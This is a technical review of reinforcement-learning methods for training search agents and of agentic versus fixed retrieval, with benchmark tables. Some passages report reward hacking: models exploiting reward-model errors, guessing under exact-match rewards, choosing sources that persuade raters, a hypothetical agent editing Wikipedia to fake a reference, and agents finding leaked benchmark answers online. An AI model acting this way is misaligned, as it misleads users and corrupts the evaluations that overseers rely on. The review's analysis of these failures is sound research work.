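*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton et al., 2021) gave GPT-3 a text-only web browser. The model could search Bing, follow a link, scroll, find a string on a page, save a quotation, or stop and answer. After each action it received only a summary of the current state, and it wrote its answer from the quotations it had saved.

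GPT-3 had not been trained to use these commands, so the researchers recorded people using the same browser to answer about 6,000 questions. Most of the questions came from ELI5, a Reddit forum where users ask for simple explanations. The researchers then trained GPT-3 to predict the commands that people had issued.

A model trained only to imitate people is unlikely to do much better than they do. The researchers therefore collected about 21,500 comparisons, in which a person saw two answers to the same question, each with its references, and chose the better one. They used about 16,000 of these to train a reward model, which scores an answer by how much people would probably like it.

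They tried two ways of using the scores. In rejection sampling, the system writes 64 answers and keeps the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, training adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Compared with a single answer from the imitation model, people preferred the best of 64 answers 68% of the time and the reinforcement-learning model's answers 58% of the time. Combining the two methods added little. Nakano and colleagues suggest that rejection sampling may have done better because 64 attempts can visit many more websites, and because reinforcement learning may exploit the reward model's mistakes more easily.

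The best system, which combined imitation with rejection sampling, beat the human demonstrators' answers in 56% of comparisons and the top-voted Reddit answers in 69%. However, it needed thousands of human judgments for training and 64 attempts at each question.

### Search-R1: reward for a correct answer

Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Search-R1*, trained models without demonstrations or human preferences. Their method needs only questions with known answers. They applied it to Qwen2.5, a family of open models, in versions with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. Training repeats these steps:

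1. The model receives a question and instructions to reason first, to put any search query between two special markers, and to put its answer between two others.
2. It writes some reasoning and, if it chooses, a query.
3. As in Search-o1, a program pauses the model and runs the search, but it inserts the top three passages without condensing them.
4. The model continues from the extended text and can search again, up to a limit of four actions.
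5. When the model gives an answer, the program compares it with the reference. An exact match earns a reward of 1, and anything else earns 0.
6. An update makes the model's choices more likely if the reward was better than expected and less likely if it was worse.

Researchers call one complete attempt, from question to answer, a rollout. Training looks for the weights θ that maximise

E[ r(x, y) ] − β × KL( π_θ ‖ π_ref )

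Here x is a question, y is a rollout, r is its reward, and E is the average over questions and rollouts. The second term penalizes the trained model, π_θ, for drifting from a reference model, π_ref, which is normally the model that training started from. KL measures how much the two models' predictions differ. Jin and colleagues set β to 0.001, so the penalty is mild.

### How the update works

The program can check an answer, but it cannot calculate how a small change in a query would have changed the search results. Training therefore works by trial and error, comparing each rollout's reward with an expected reward. The difference is called the advantage.

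Jin and colleagues tested two algorithms that estimate the expected reward in different ways. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) trains a second network, the critic, to predict the reward from the text so far. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) has the model attempt each question several times, five in this case, and uses the group's average reward. In the usual version, the advantage of rollout i is

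Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

If two of the five attempts are correct, the mean reward is 0.4 and the standard deviation is 0.49, so each correct attempt has an advantage of about +1.22 and each wrong one about −0.82. The update makes the tokens in the correct attempts more likely and those in the wrong attempts less likely.

A few lucky attempts could push the model a long way in a bad direction, so both algorithms limit each update. Once a token's probability has moved 20% from its old value in the desired direction, moving it further doesn't increase the training objective.

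GRPO learned faster but sometimes collapsed late in training, while PPO was more stable. With the 7-billion-parameter base model, which had no instruction training, PPO reached an average score of 43.1% and GRPO 35.0%. With the instruction-tuned version, GRPO reached 39.6% and PPO 38.5%.

### Leaving retrieved text out of the loss

A rollout contains text that the model wrote and passages that the search engine inserted. If the update covered both, it would train the model on the passages as if the model had written them. After a correct answer, the model would become more likely to reproduce the Wikipedia passages it had received. After a wrong answer, it would become less likely to produce similar text, even if the passages were accurate and the model had misread them. Neither change would improve the model's queries or reasoning.

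Jin and colleagues therefore mask the retrieved tokens, so the model still reads them but they don't contribute to the update or the KL penalty. With the 7-billion-parameter base model, masking raised the average score from 34.3% to 43.1%, with gains on every dataset, and made training more stable. With the 3-billion-parameter base model, the average rose from 26.2% to 30.3%, although the unmasked version did slightly better on two of the seven datasets. *Information-Gain Calibrated On-Policy Distillation for Deep Search Agents* (2026) also computes its training losses only on tokens that the model wrote.

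### Search-R1 against fixed pipelines

The training questions came from Natural Questions and HotpotQA, a set of multi-hop questions about Wikipedia. The tests used those two datasets and five others: TriviaQA, PopQA, 2WikiMultihopQA, MuSiQue and Bamboogle, a hand-written set of 125 two-hop questions. Every system that searched used the same retriever and the same copy of Wikipedia. These are average exact-match scores over the seven datasets (%), using the better of the base and instruction-tuned versions for the trained models:

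| System | 3 billion parameters | 7 billion | 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 13.4 | 18.1 | 22.7 |
| One search, then answer | 27.0 | 30.4 | 28.1 |
| IRCoT | 18.1 | 23.9 | 22.1 |
| Search-o1 | 25.5 | 20.6 | 31.0 |
| Reinforcement learning without search | 22.9 | 27.6 | 35.7 |
| Search-R1 | 32.5 | 43.1 | 47.9 |

Search-R1's advantage over a single search grew with model size. At 7 billion parameters, it scored 19.6% on MuSiQue and 43.2% on Bamboogle, compared with 5.8% and 20.8% for a single search.

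The comparison somewhat overstates how much the model learned about searching. Nobody had trained the pipelines in the second, third and fourth rows on these datasets, whereas Search-R1 was trained with a reward for exact matches, which also teaches a model to give short answers in the expected form. The model trained without search had the same advantage and scored far lower, so searching clearly contributed. But Jin and colleagues did not test how much of the gain came from better answering and how much from controlling the search, which they could have done by training a model with the same reward and a single fixed search.

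Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ReSearch*, used a very similar method with GRPO and also masked the retrieved text. Their reward was the F1 score instead of exact match, and a wrong answer in the right format earned 0.1. They trained only on MuSiQue, with 19,938 questions. Besides exact match, they had GPT-4o mini judge whether each answer meant the same as the reference. The table compares their instruction-tuned model with 7 billion parameters with the best untrained method on each dataset (%):

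| Dataset | Untrained, exact match | ReSearch, exact match | Untrained, judged | ReSearch, judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 34.4 | 43.5 | 52.2 | 63.6 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 27.9 | 47.6 | 31.9 | 54.2 |
| MuSiQue | 8.7 | 22.3 | 16.1 | 33.4 |
| Bamboogle | 24.8 | 42.4 | 36.8 | 54.4 |

The gains are about as large under the judge, which accepts different wording, so they can't come mainly from learning the expected answer format.

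### One reward for every search

Rewarding only the final answer does not discourage unnecessary searches, as an example from Jin and colleagues shows. The question was "Curious is a women's fragrance by a singer born in what city and state?" A model trained without search guessed Beyoncé and answered Houston. Search-R1 searched for the fragrance and found that the singer was Britney Spears, then searched for her birthplace and found McComb, Mississippi. It made a third search, which it didn't need, for the location of "McComb, Mississippi" before giving the correct answer.

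The birthplace search supplied the answer and the location search didn't help, but the rollout earned a single reward of 1. GRPO gives the tokens of both queries the same advantage, so the update encourages both. When a model searches well but then misreads the evidence, the update discourages the good searches along with the misreading.

Over many rollouts, useful searches should appear more often in successful attempts, but this is a slow and noisy way to learn which searches helped. PPO's critic can help in principle. Once the model has found the birthplace, the critic should already predict a correct answer, so the location search gets little credit, but it still isn't penalized.

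Jin and colleagues interpret the extra search as the model verifying its answer, and a second search can catch a mistake. But a reward based only on the final answer doesn't show whether the search was useful or wasted. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem.

### Rewards for single steps

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *HiPRAG*, had the model divide its reasoning into steps, each of which either searches or relies on memory. They tested every step during training. For a search step, the model answers the query again without searching. If a second language model judges that this answer matches the step's conclusion, the search was unnecessary. For a memory step, a language model checks the facts, and an error means that the model should have searched. The reward is

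R = 0.8 A + 0.2 F + 0.4 × A × F × (good steps / all steps)

A is 1 if the final answer is correct, and F is 1 if the format is correct. If the location search were the only bad step in the *Curious* rollout, the reward would be 1 + 0.4 × 2/3, or about 1.27. Without that search it would be 1.40.

On the same seven datasets, this raised the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter model from 61.2% to 67.2%. The accuracy measure accepts any answer that contains the reference answer, so these figures are not comparable with Search-R1's exact-match scores. The share of searches that were unnecessary fell from 5.2% to 2.3%, and the share of memory steps with errors fell from 43.3% to 32.6%.

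A test with a smaller model, with 3 billion parameters, shows where the gain came from:

| Steps that count towards the bonus | Accuracy (%) | Unnecessary searches (%) | Memory steps with errors (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.3 | 6.1 | 47.5 |
| Search steps only | 58.8 | 4.9 | 52.7 |
| Memory steps only | 63.3 | 6.6 | 16.9 |
| Both | 64.1 | 4.9 | 38.1 |

Most of the improvement came from discouraging the model from relying on faulty memory. On its own, discouraging unnecessary searches made the model less likely to search and slightly less accurate. The test also counts a search as unnecessary when it confirms an answer the model could have given without it, although a user who wants a source might still want that search.

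### Rewards for information gained

Wang, Dai and colleagues introduced Information Gain-based Policy Optimization (IGPO) in 2025, which measures how much each turn helps without using a second model as a judge. According to *A²TGPO* (2026), IGPO calculates the probability the model assigns to the reference answer after every turn, adjusted for the answer's length. The reward for an intermediate turn is the change in that probability, and the last turn earns the reward for the final answer.

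Suppose the probability of "McComb, Mississippi" is 0.05 at the start, 0.30 after the fragrance search, 0.90 after the birthplace search and 0.91 after the location search. The rewards for the three searches would be 0.25, 0.60 and 0.01. Calculating them takes one extra pass through the model for each turn.

The signal depends on how well the model's probabilities reflect its progress. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment, says IGPO's main limitation is that it needs a reliable estimate at every turn. A passage that mentions the right answer for the wrong reason could also raise the probability. The method also needs a reference answer specific enough to score.

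Later researchers have applied information gain to other parts of training. *Information Gain-based Rollout Policy Optimization* (2026) uses it to decide which partly finished searches to continue, so that training spends less compute on unpromising ones. *CIGPO* (2026) uses it to reward an agent for choosing which blocks of a local document to read.

### Repairing a rollout and planning ahead

*Search-R2* (He, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tries to repair bad rollouts instead of only scoring them. One language model serves as both actor and refiner. The actor reasons and searches like Search-R1. The refiner judges whether the whole rollout makes sense and, if not, picks the step where it first went wrong. The actor then rewrites the rollout from that step on. In the paper's example, a noisy search result leads Search-R1 to Emilio Aguinaldo on a question about Manuel Quezon, and it never recovers.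 Search-R2 cuts the rollout at the mistake and redirects the search.

A correct answer earns a reward of 1 plus the share of retrieved passages that an outside judge considers useful, and a wrong answer earns 0. If three of nine passages were useful, a correct answer would earn 1.33, and if three of six were useful, it would earn 1.5. On seven datasets, He and colleagues report consistent gains over Search-R1 and similar systems, with models of 7 to 32 billion parameters.

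Chen, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *APEX-Searcher*, separated planning from searching, because a wrong final answer does not reveal whether the plan or the search was at fault. Given "Who is the maternal grandfather of Antiochus X Eusebes?", the planner writes "Who is the mother of Antiochus X Eusebes?" and "Who is the father of #1?", where #1 stands for the first answer. Training rewards the planner for matching a human-written breakdown of the question:

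reward = 2 × matched sub-questions / (sub-questions written + sub-questions in the human version)

If the planner writes three sub-questions and two of them match the two in a human plan, it earns 0.8. The matching ignores order and allows for paraphrase. A separate model learns to carry out the plan by imitating 14,604 worked examples. Without a plan or any of this training, the 7-billion-parameter instruction-tuned model averaged 27.6% exact match on four multi-hop datasets. Adding an untrained planner raised the average to 30.4%, training the planner to 33.8%, and training the search model as well to 37.6%.

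The method's advantage over earlier ones is smaller than the comparison table suggests. The table's 32.4% average for Search-R1 is for the instruction-tuned version. In Jin and colleagues' results, the version built on the base model averages 36.1% on the same four datasets. The method also needs human-written plans, which few question datasets include.

### Training the retriever for the agent

All of these methods train the model that writes the queries and leave the search engine unchanged. *Agentic-R* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) trains the retriever as well. This is difficult because the datasets provide reference answers for their questions but not for the queries an agent writes along the way.

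For each query, the retriever, initially the widely used E5, fetches 20 candidate passages. A large language model rates each passage's relevance to the query from 0 to 100. The agent also continues its rollout with only that passage as the search result, and the researchers check whether its final answer is correct. The best passage becomes a positive example if it led to a correct answer and scored at least 60 for relevance, and lower-ranked passages become negatives. Training then works much as it did for DPR.

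A better retriever helps the agent learn, and a better agent writes better queries for training the retriever, so the researchers alternated between training the two. Results improved for two rounds but not in a third. With the trained agent, the trained retriever reached an average exact match of 45.0% over the seven datasets, compared with 41.7% for E5. It also improved the results of two agents it had not been trained with by about two points each. Compared with a retriever trained by the REPLUG method, it reduced the number of searches by about 10% on HotpotQA and 15% on TriviaQA.

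Like Lewis and colleagues in 2020, Liu and colleagues use success at answering to train the retriever, but their comparison of passages also takes into account the rest of a multi-step search. Removing the relevance rating from training lowered the score by 1.7 points after one round, and removing the check on the final answer lowered it by 1.1.

### What makes a training question useful

The model learns most from questions it sometimes answers correctly and sometimes doesn't. Under GRPO, if all five attempts at a question earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing about searching from that question. This happens both with questions it can always answer from memory and with questions it can never answer. A model with a 50% chance of answering correctly will have mixed results in 94% of groups of five attempts, compared with 23% for a 5% chance and 5% for a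 1% chance.

The question also needs an answer that a program can check and that the corpus contains. Varied and difficult questions seem to help. Chen, Li and colleagues chose MuSiQue for its many types of multi-hop question and its quality control. Their 7-billion-parameter base model scored 44.7% on 2WikiMultihopQA and 21.7% on MuSiQue, while Search-R1, which had trained on easier questions, scored 38.2% and 19.6%. Search-R1 did better on HotpotQA, one of its training sets. The two projects also used different rewards and numbers of passages, so this is only weak evidence that the questions made the difference.

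Nakano and colleagues recommend training on questions chosen to mislead the model. They had trained WebGPT mostly on ordinary Reddit questions, and when they tested it on common misconceptions, it sometimes quoted very unreliable sources. One of its answers was that the power of thought can make a wish come true.

### What the rewards leave out

Search-R1, ReSearch, HiPRAG and Agentic-R all used a 2018 copy of Wikipedia and short-answer questions for training. Tang and colleagues note that short-answer questions over Wikipedia are also the most widely used test setting. Wikipedia has few of the advertisements, outdated pages and conflicting claims that agents encounter on the web, and short reference answers cannot be used to judge whether a long report is complete or balanced.

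Exact-match rewards also encourage guessing. A wrong answer and "I could not find this" both earn 0, so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected reward. If a wrong answer earned −1 instead, guessing would be better only when the model was more than 50% likely to be right. WebGPT, which learned from human preferences, also almost always tried to answer the questions about misconceptions, whereas GPT-3 replied "I have no comment" 49% of the time when given a prompt that encouraged caution. WebGPT was still truthful more often overall.

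These rewards also don't check whether the retrieved passages support the answer. Under Search-R1, a model that finds nothing relevant and guesses correctly gets the same reward as one that answers correctly from good evidence. WebGPT's raters did look at references, but Nakano and colleagues warn that this encourages a model to pick sources that raters will find convincing, even if those sources misrepresent the evidence as a whole. They saw early signs of this in WebGPT, which tended to accept the assumptions in a question.

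More detailed rewards create new ways to score well without searching well. If a reward counted useful passages regardless of the answer, a model could collect passages without ever solving the problem, so He and colleagues reward only correct answers. Wu, Zhang and colleagues saw a milder form of this problem in HiPRAG. When they raised the weight of the bonus for good steps from 0.4 to 0.6, the 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 64.1% to 62.5%. They attribute the drop to the large bonus favouring short, cautious plans over extra steps that might correct a mistake.

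Nakano and colleagues also noted that a model whose browser let it fill in forms could edit Wikipedia to create a reliable-looking reference for its own answer. If the model ever stumbled on this trick, reinforcement learning would probably strengthen the behavior. They judged the risk very low for WebGPT because it could only send queries to Bing and follow existing links. But they argued that developers should have to meet a higher standard of proof before giving more capable models access to the web, even during training.

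## Does giving the model control of retrieval make answers more accurate?

Letting the model control retrieval helps most when a single search can't find the evidence, where it can improve accuracy greatly. On questions that one good search can answer, an agent does about as well as a well-built fixed pipeline or slightly worse, and it uses several times as many tokens. Much of the published evidence is hard to interpret because the systems compared differ in more than whether the model controls the search.

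### What a fair comparison keeps equal

A fair comparison of model-controlled and fixed retrieval needs the same language model, corpus and retriever in both systems. Otherwise, a gain from a stronger model or a better embedding can look like a benefit of letting the model control retrieval. Training should match too, but it did not in the comparison where Search-R1 beat a single search.

The search and token budget is the hardest thing to equalise when comparing an agent with a fixed pipeline. An agent that searches nine times reads far more text than a pipeline that searches once, and the pipeline could have used the same number of tokens to read more passages or run a reranker. *Quantifying the Accuracy and Cost Impact of Design Decisions* (2026) points out that studies often report accuracy gains without limiting the system's tool use. It describes a test harness that shows the model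 how many searches and tokens it has left and blocks any call beyond the limit.

A fixed corpus also makes a comparison repeatable. Vuong and colleagues used fixed collections for this reason and accepted that such tests leave out the changing content of the live web. Even with a fixed corpus, a small difference between two systems may be noise, since repeated answers disagreed 14.3% of the time in Ning, Li and Kong's *Agentic RAG Evaluation* (2026).

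### One agent against one pipeline

*Is Agentic RAG worth it?* (Ferrazzi, Cvjeticanin and colleagues, 2026) compared three systems that shared an embedding model and document collections. Plain RAG searched once, using the user's wording. The "enhanced" pipeline could add three fixed steps: a router that decides whether to search, a rewriter that rewords the query, and a reranker. The agent had a single search tool. It could skip the search, reword the query or search again, and it never took more than three turns.

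They used four datasets: financial questions (FiQA), Natural Questions, factual claims (FEVER), and posts from a forum about English grammar, where the task is to find earlier posts with the same question.

The first test was whether each system searched when it should. For three of the datasets, Ferrazzi and colleagues mixed 250 questions that suited the collection with 250 off-topic ones written by GPT-4o. The pipeline's router compared each question with stored examples of both kinds, while the agent chose whether to search. The agent's model was GPT-4o, according to the paper's preprint.

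| | Financial questions | Grammar forum | FEVER claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Router, recall | 95.1 | 94.7 | 84.4 |
| Router, F1 | 95.7 | 96.6 | 87.9 |
| Agent, recall | 97.7 | 100 | 49.3 |
| Agent, F1 | 98.8 | 99.8 | 64.6 |

Recall here is the share of suitable questions on which the system searched. F1 combines recall with precision, the share of searches that were for suitable questions. The agent did slightly better on the two narrow subjects and needed no stored examples, but it did far worse on FEVER.

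The agent's low recall on FEVER means that it skipped about half the searches it needed. Ferrazzi and colleagues instead attribute the low recall to the agent often searching when it should not have, but needless searches lower precision without affecting recall. Plain RAG has a recall of 100 because it always searches. The agent's recall of 49.3 and F1 of 64.6 imply a precision of about 94%, so it must have searched on about 123 of the 250 suitable claims and only about 8 of the 250 unsuitable ones.

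GPT-4o probably recognised many of the claims and answered from memory, even though its prompt warned that its knowledge might be outdated. GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model used in the cost tests, also often skipped the search tool. The FEVER figures deserve some caution because the results table includes the dataset, although the researchers say in an appendix that they excluded it. They also say there that the suitable and unsuitable FEVER questions were too similar to separate well.

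### Rewriting the query and refining the results

The second test measured how well each system ranked the relevant documents after rewriting the query. The pipeline always used a method called HyDE, in which a language model (GPT-4o here) writes a short passage that answers the question and the system searches with that passage. The agent could rewrite the query or leave it alone. The scores are nDCG@10 multiplied by 100:

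| System | Financial questions | Natural Questions | FEVER | Grammar forum | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain RAG | 45.3 | 43.7 | 66.2 | 45.8 | 50.3 |
| Pipeline with rewriting | 43.5 | 43.9 | 81.1 | 42.8 | 52.8 |
| Agent | 43.2 | 51.7 | 83.1 | 44.3 | 55.6 |

The agent's 2.8-point lead over the pipeline comes mostly from Natural Questions, where it was 7.8 points ahead. On the financial questions and the grammar forum, plain RAG beat both of the others, so rewriting hurt results there in both systems. Rewriting helped most on FEVER, where the inputs are statements rather than questions.

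The third test compared how the two systems improve a first set of results. The pipeline reranked the top 20 documents, while the agent could search again. Ferrazzi and colleagues ran this test on only two datasets because they estimated that the agent would need more than seven days for each of the other two.

| System | Financial questions | Grammar forum | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain RAG | 45.0 | 46.0 | 45.5 |
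| Pipeline with reranker | 49.0 | 47.0 | 48.0 |
| Pipeline with reranker and rewriting | 51.0 | 48.0 | 49.5 |
| Agent | 43.4 | 44.4 | 43.9 |

The agent scored lower than plain RAG. It searched a second time in only 10% of cases, and when it did, an average of 53% of the documents stayed the same. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of giving the model control of retrieval, though, because the agent had no reranker. A designer could put one inside the agent's search tool, which Ferrazzi and colleagues recommend but did not test.

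The scoring also puts the agent at a disadvantage because it covers only the last search, although the agent reads the results of all its searches. In one example, a user asks about the difference between "these" and "those", and the agent's final list cites posts from both its first and second searches.

### Answers and cost in the same study

Ferrazzi and colleagues scored both systems' final answers only on the financial questions. They used four sizes of Qwen3, a family of open models. Another language model judged whether each answer was correct and complete, with no reference answer in its instructions.

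| Qwen3 size (parameters) | Pipeline, answers judged correct (%) | Agent (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 51.4 | 58.4 |
| 4 billion | 90.9 | 87.3 |
| 8 billion | 93.7 | 91.0 |
| 32 billion | 95.5 | 91.8 |

The pipeline did better with the three larger models. With the largest, it led by 3.7 points, or about 24 of the 648 questions. The agent did better only with the smallest model, whose answers were poor in both systems.

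On average, the agent used 3.3 times as many input tokens and 1.9 times as many output tokens as the pipeline, and took 1.5 times as long. Reranking took at most 2% of the pipeline's running time and raised the average ranking score by 2.5 points. Rewriting took almost half of the running time, and adding it to the reranker raised the score by another 1.5 points. A designer with a plain pipeline should therefore probably add a reranker before considering an agent.

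These are modest agents by current standards. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and the Qwen3 models had no special training for search, so the study is better evidence about adding a simple loop to an ordinary model than about agents trained to search.

### A better ranking, 160 times slower

In *Beyond Semantic Similarity: Performance and Costs of Agentic Retrieval for Complex Tasks*, Esfandiarpoor, Osmulski and colleagues at NVIDIA (2026) found a larger benefit with stronger models. They gave an agent the results of an ordinary dense search and asked it to find whatever was missing. The agent could search again with the same embedding model, write down its reasoning, and return a ranked list of documents. (Li and colleagues' study of command-line search has the same main title.)

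They tested it on ViDoRe v3, a set of business documents in six languages, and BRIGHT, whose questions require reasoning to connect them with the relevant text. A math problem, for instance, may share few words with the theorem that solves it. These are the nDCG@10 scores, again multiplied by 100:

| System | ViDoRe v3 | BRIGHT |
|---|---|---|
| Small embedding model, one search | 55.8 | 19.6 |
| Small embedding model, agent on GPT-OSS-120B | 62.4 | 33.9 |
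| Best embedding model, one search | 64.4 | 38.3 |
| Best embedding model, agent on GPT-OSS-120B | 66.4 | 41.3 |
| Best embedding model, agent on Claude Opus 4.5 | 69.2 | 50.8 |

The headline gain of 8.7 points is the average of 4.9 on ViDoRe v3 and 12.5 on BRIGHT, both with Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model. With GPT-OSS-120B, the gain over the same embedding model was only 2 to 3 points. On ViDoRe v3, Opus searched 9.2 times per question and GPT-OSS searched 2.4 times, which may explain part of the difference.

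The agent made up for about half of the small embedding model's weakness. But replacing the small embedding model with the better one raised scores more than adding the GPT-OSS agent did, by 8.5 points versus 6.6 on ViDoRe v3 and 18.7 versus 14.3 on BRIGHT. A better embedding model also adds very little time to each search.

The agent took an average of 107.4 seconds and about 764,000 input tokens per question, compared with 0.67 seconds for a single search. These figures come from ViDoRe v3 alone and average the two language models. At $5 per million, the tokens would cost about $3.80, though providers usually charge less for text that a model rereads within a run. Users would notice a smaller difference in time than 160-fold, because a complete RAG system also has to write the answer. If writing took five seconds, the totals would be about 112 and 6 seconds.

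A specialised system can still beat a general agent on the kind of task it specialises in. INF-X-Retriever, which led the BRIGHT leaderboard in March 2026, scored 63.4 on that benchmark, against the agent's 50.9. On ViDoRe v3, however, it scored 51.0 against the agent's 69.2. Even with the agent's embedding model, it reached only 62.3, less than that embedding model achieved in one ordinary search. The agent worked on both collections without changes, which is useful to a designer who doesn't know in advance what people will ask.

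### Why a better ranking need not give a better answer

Esfandiarpoor and colleagues scored how well documents were ranked and did not have the system generate answers. A ranking score can improve without making any difference to a generator. Suppose a question needs one passage, which the pipeline ranks fourth and the agent ranks first. The agent's nDCG@10 is 1 and the pipeline's is 0.43, but a generator that reads the top five passages gets the evidence either way.

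A ranking can also score well but leave the question unanswerable. If a multi-hop question needs two passages and the system finds only one, at rank 1, the score is 0.61, higher than the 0.43 in the first case, where the generator received all the necessary information.

The generator may also already know the answer, or misread a passage that contains it. Testing whether an agent helps users therefore requires checking the final answers, because ranking scores only measure how well it finds documents.

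### Final answers on simple and multi-hop questions

On single-hop questions, an agent can do well by reading less. *When Knowledge Is Not Free* (2026) tests an agent that must buy evidence within a budget. On Natural Questions, the agent reached an F1 of 49.93 with an average of 2.47 passages. It outperformed every fixed method for selecting passages and spent far less than those methods did at their high-budget settings.

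The paper presents this result cautiously, because how well an agent controlled its spending depended on the model and the task, and agents tended to misjudge when they had enough evidence. The test concerns how many passages to buy, so it doesn't contradict Jeong and colleagues' finding that extra rounds of searching barely changed scores on the same dataset.

Multi-hop questions benefit from several searches, but the model need not control every part of the process. *Dissecting Agentic RAG* (2026) examined the components of an agentic system, using Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters and 5,000 questions from HotpotQA. Breaking the question into sub-questions improved accuracy but made the system noticeably slower. A reranker was worth using for every question.

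Letting the system choose between keyword and dense search for each sub-question was less successful. The router chose BM25 keyword search whenever it saw a name. Almost every multi-hop sub-question contains one, so the router sent most queries to BM25 and lost the benefit of dense search. Running both searches every time avoids that mistake. An agentic system's accuracy can therefore come from one or two parts, which a designer may be able to build into a fixed pipeline.

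Repeated searching also seems to help with long documents. *AgenticRAG* (2026) reports that an agent answered 92% of questions correctly on FinanceBench, which covers companies' financial filings. It answered 94% correctly when given the right evidence, so better retrieval could have added at most about two points. The agent used an average of 114,800 tokens per question, 7.8 times as many as a single search. On BRIGHT, it used 2.6 times as many tokens, and the share of relevant documents it placed first rose from 8.4% to 49.6%.

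More delegation does not always help. In *Deep Agentic Search for Repository-Level Code Question Answering*, Rafiei Oskooei, Ilci and colleagues (2026) tested two agents on questions about software. One searched an index of the code, and the other sent a subagent to explore the files and report back. The first answered 65.2% of the questions correctly and the second 46.2%, and the first agent's correct answers cost less than half as much each. Of the second agent's failures, 41.8% occurred in handoffs between it and its subagent, and most of those ended in a confident wrong answer. The two agents differed in both search method and delegation, so the accuracy gap can't be attributed to delegation alone.

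### BrowseComp

BrowseComp is OpenAI's test of whether a model can find obscure facts on the live web. Its 1,266 questions each have a short answer that is easy to check but hard to find. One published example asks for a fictional character who sometimes speaks to the audience, has a backstory involving selfless ascetics, is known for his humour, and had a television show of fewer than 50 episodes between the 1960s and 1980s. The answer is Plastic Man. (BrowseComp-Plus, the test that Liu and Zhu used, replaces the live web with a fixed collection.)

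The best models now answer about nine in ten of the questions. At the launch of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gave these scores:

| Model | BrowseComp (%) |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 91.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90.4 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 87.4 |

These scores are each model's best at any level of reasoning effort, and the companies allow a great deal of searching. Anthropic gave Opus 5 a budget of 10 million tokens, according to Steel.dev, whose leaderboard collects published scores. GPT-5.6 Sol rose to 92.2% when OpenAI ran four agents in parallel. Differences of a point or two may therefore reflect the settings as much as the models.

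OpenRouter's *BrowseComp*, a benchmark page from a company that sells access to many models, shows how much of a score comes from repeated searching. OpenRouter kept the model fixed and varied the number of search turns. These are the results for Claude Opus 5 with Perplexity's search engine; the last column is the cost divided by the share of correct answers:

| Search allowance | Correct (%) | Cost per question | Cost per correct answer |
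|---|---|---|---|
| One search before the model starts | 11.0 | $0.42 | $3.82 |
| 1 turn | 35.8 | $0.14 | $0.39 |
| 5 turns | 66.5 | $0.51 | $0.77 |
| 25 turns | 89.0 | $0.99 | $1.11 |

The first row is close to a fixed pipeline because the program searches with the question itself and the model has no further control. OpenRouter ran it with lower reasoning effort than the rows below it, which all used the same effort, so control accounts for only part of the jump from 11.0%. The model read only excerpts from the search results, so these scores are somewhat below those of agents that can open pages.

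The turn limit can change which model scores higher. With one turn, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 46.3% and Opus 5 scored 35.8%. With 25 turns, Opus 5 scored 89.0% and Sol scored 82.4%. DeepSeek V4 Flash, a much cheaper model, scored 77.0% with 25 turns at under 8 cents per question, although OpenRouter tested that setting on only 100 questions. That was higher than Opus 5 scored with five turns, at more than six times the cost.

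BrowseComp is a poor guide to ordinary use because its questions are designed so that a single search will fail. A pipeline that does badly on them may still answer a company's everyday questions well.

### Agents that found the answers online

An agent with live web access can also find the benchmark's answers. The dataset is encrypted and includes a marker that helps developers keep it out of training data, but the questions are public.

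Anthropic found such leaks while testing Claude Opus 4.6 and corrected the scores in the model's system card, the document that reports its safety and performance tests. An improved check flagged 11 questions that the multi-agent system had solved in an unintended way. Anthropic blocked the leaked material and ran those questions again, and 8 of the 11 answers were still correct. The multi-agent score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. For the best single-agent run, Anthropic marked three more suspect answers wrong, which lowered its score from 83.97% to 83.73%.

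These corrections are far too small to explain the high scores. But the original check missed the three single-agent cases, so a few others may remain in Anthropic's or other companies' results. The risk probably grows as more pages discuss the questions and agents search more persistently.

### Where each design wins

For a question whose answer is in one passage, a fixed pipeline with a good embedding model and a reranker is the better default. It gave better answers than the agent on the financial questions with every Qwen3 model except the smallest, and it used about a third as many input tokens. The agent's lead on Natural Questions suggests that an agent may still be worthwhile if users ask about many subjects or word their questions differently from the documents.

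Several searches are necessary when the right query depends on an earlier result, as in MuSiQue, but a designer can script some of them in advance. Giving the model control makes most sense when nobody can predict the sequence of searches, as in BrowseComp, or when the evidence is scattered through long documents.

Whether the extra accuracy is worth buying depends on the price of each additional correct answer. In OpenRouter's test, going from one turn to five cost another 37 cents per question and raised accuracy by 30.7 points, or about $1.20 per additional correct answer. Going from five turns to 25 cost about $2.13 per additional correct answer. Either price is cheap for a question that would take an analyst an hour, but expensive for a customer's question about opening times.

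A service that receives both easy and hard questions could send only the hard ones to an agent. If an agent costs 3.3 times as much as a pipeline and handles one question in five, the average cost per question is 1.46 times that of the pipeline alone. The saving depends on the router correctly identifying the hard questions, and the classifier in Adaptive-RAG chose the wrong route almost half the time.

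## How much does the choice of search method matter?

Switching search methods can change an agent's accuracy by 10 to 20 points, even if the language model stays the same. It is less clear which method is best. The first large controlled comparison, in 2025, found that dense retrieval far outperformed BM25. In 2026, other researchers traced much of that gap to BM25's settings, and some agents did well with no search index.

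### The same agents with two retrievers

Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) built *BrowseComp-Plus*, a version of BrowseComp with a fixed corpus, because the live web makes it impossible to tell a better retriever from a better agent. They gave OpenAI's o3 the 1,266 questions with their answers and had it find web pages that supported each answer. Fourteen students then spent over 400 hours checking the pages and looking for missing ones, and 830 questions passed. To make the search hard, the researchers broke each question into simpler queries and added the pages that Google returned for them. The corpus has 100,195 documents, with about six supporting each question.

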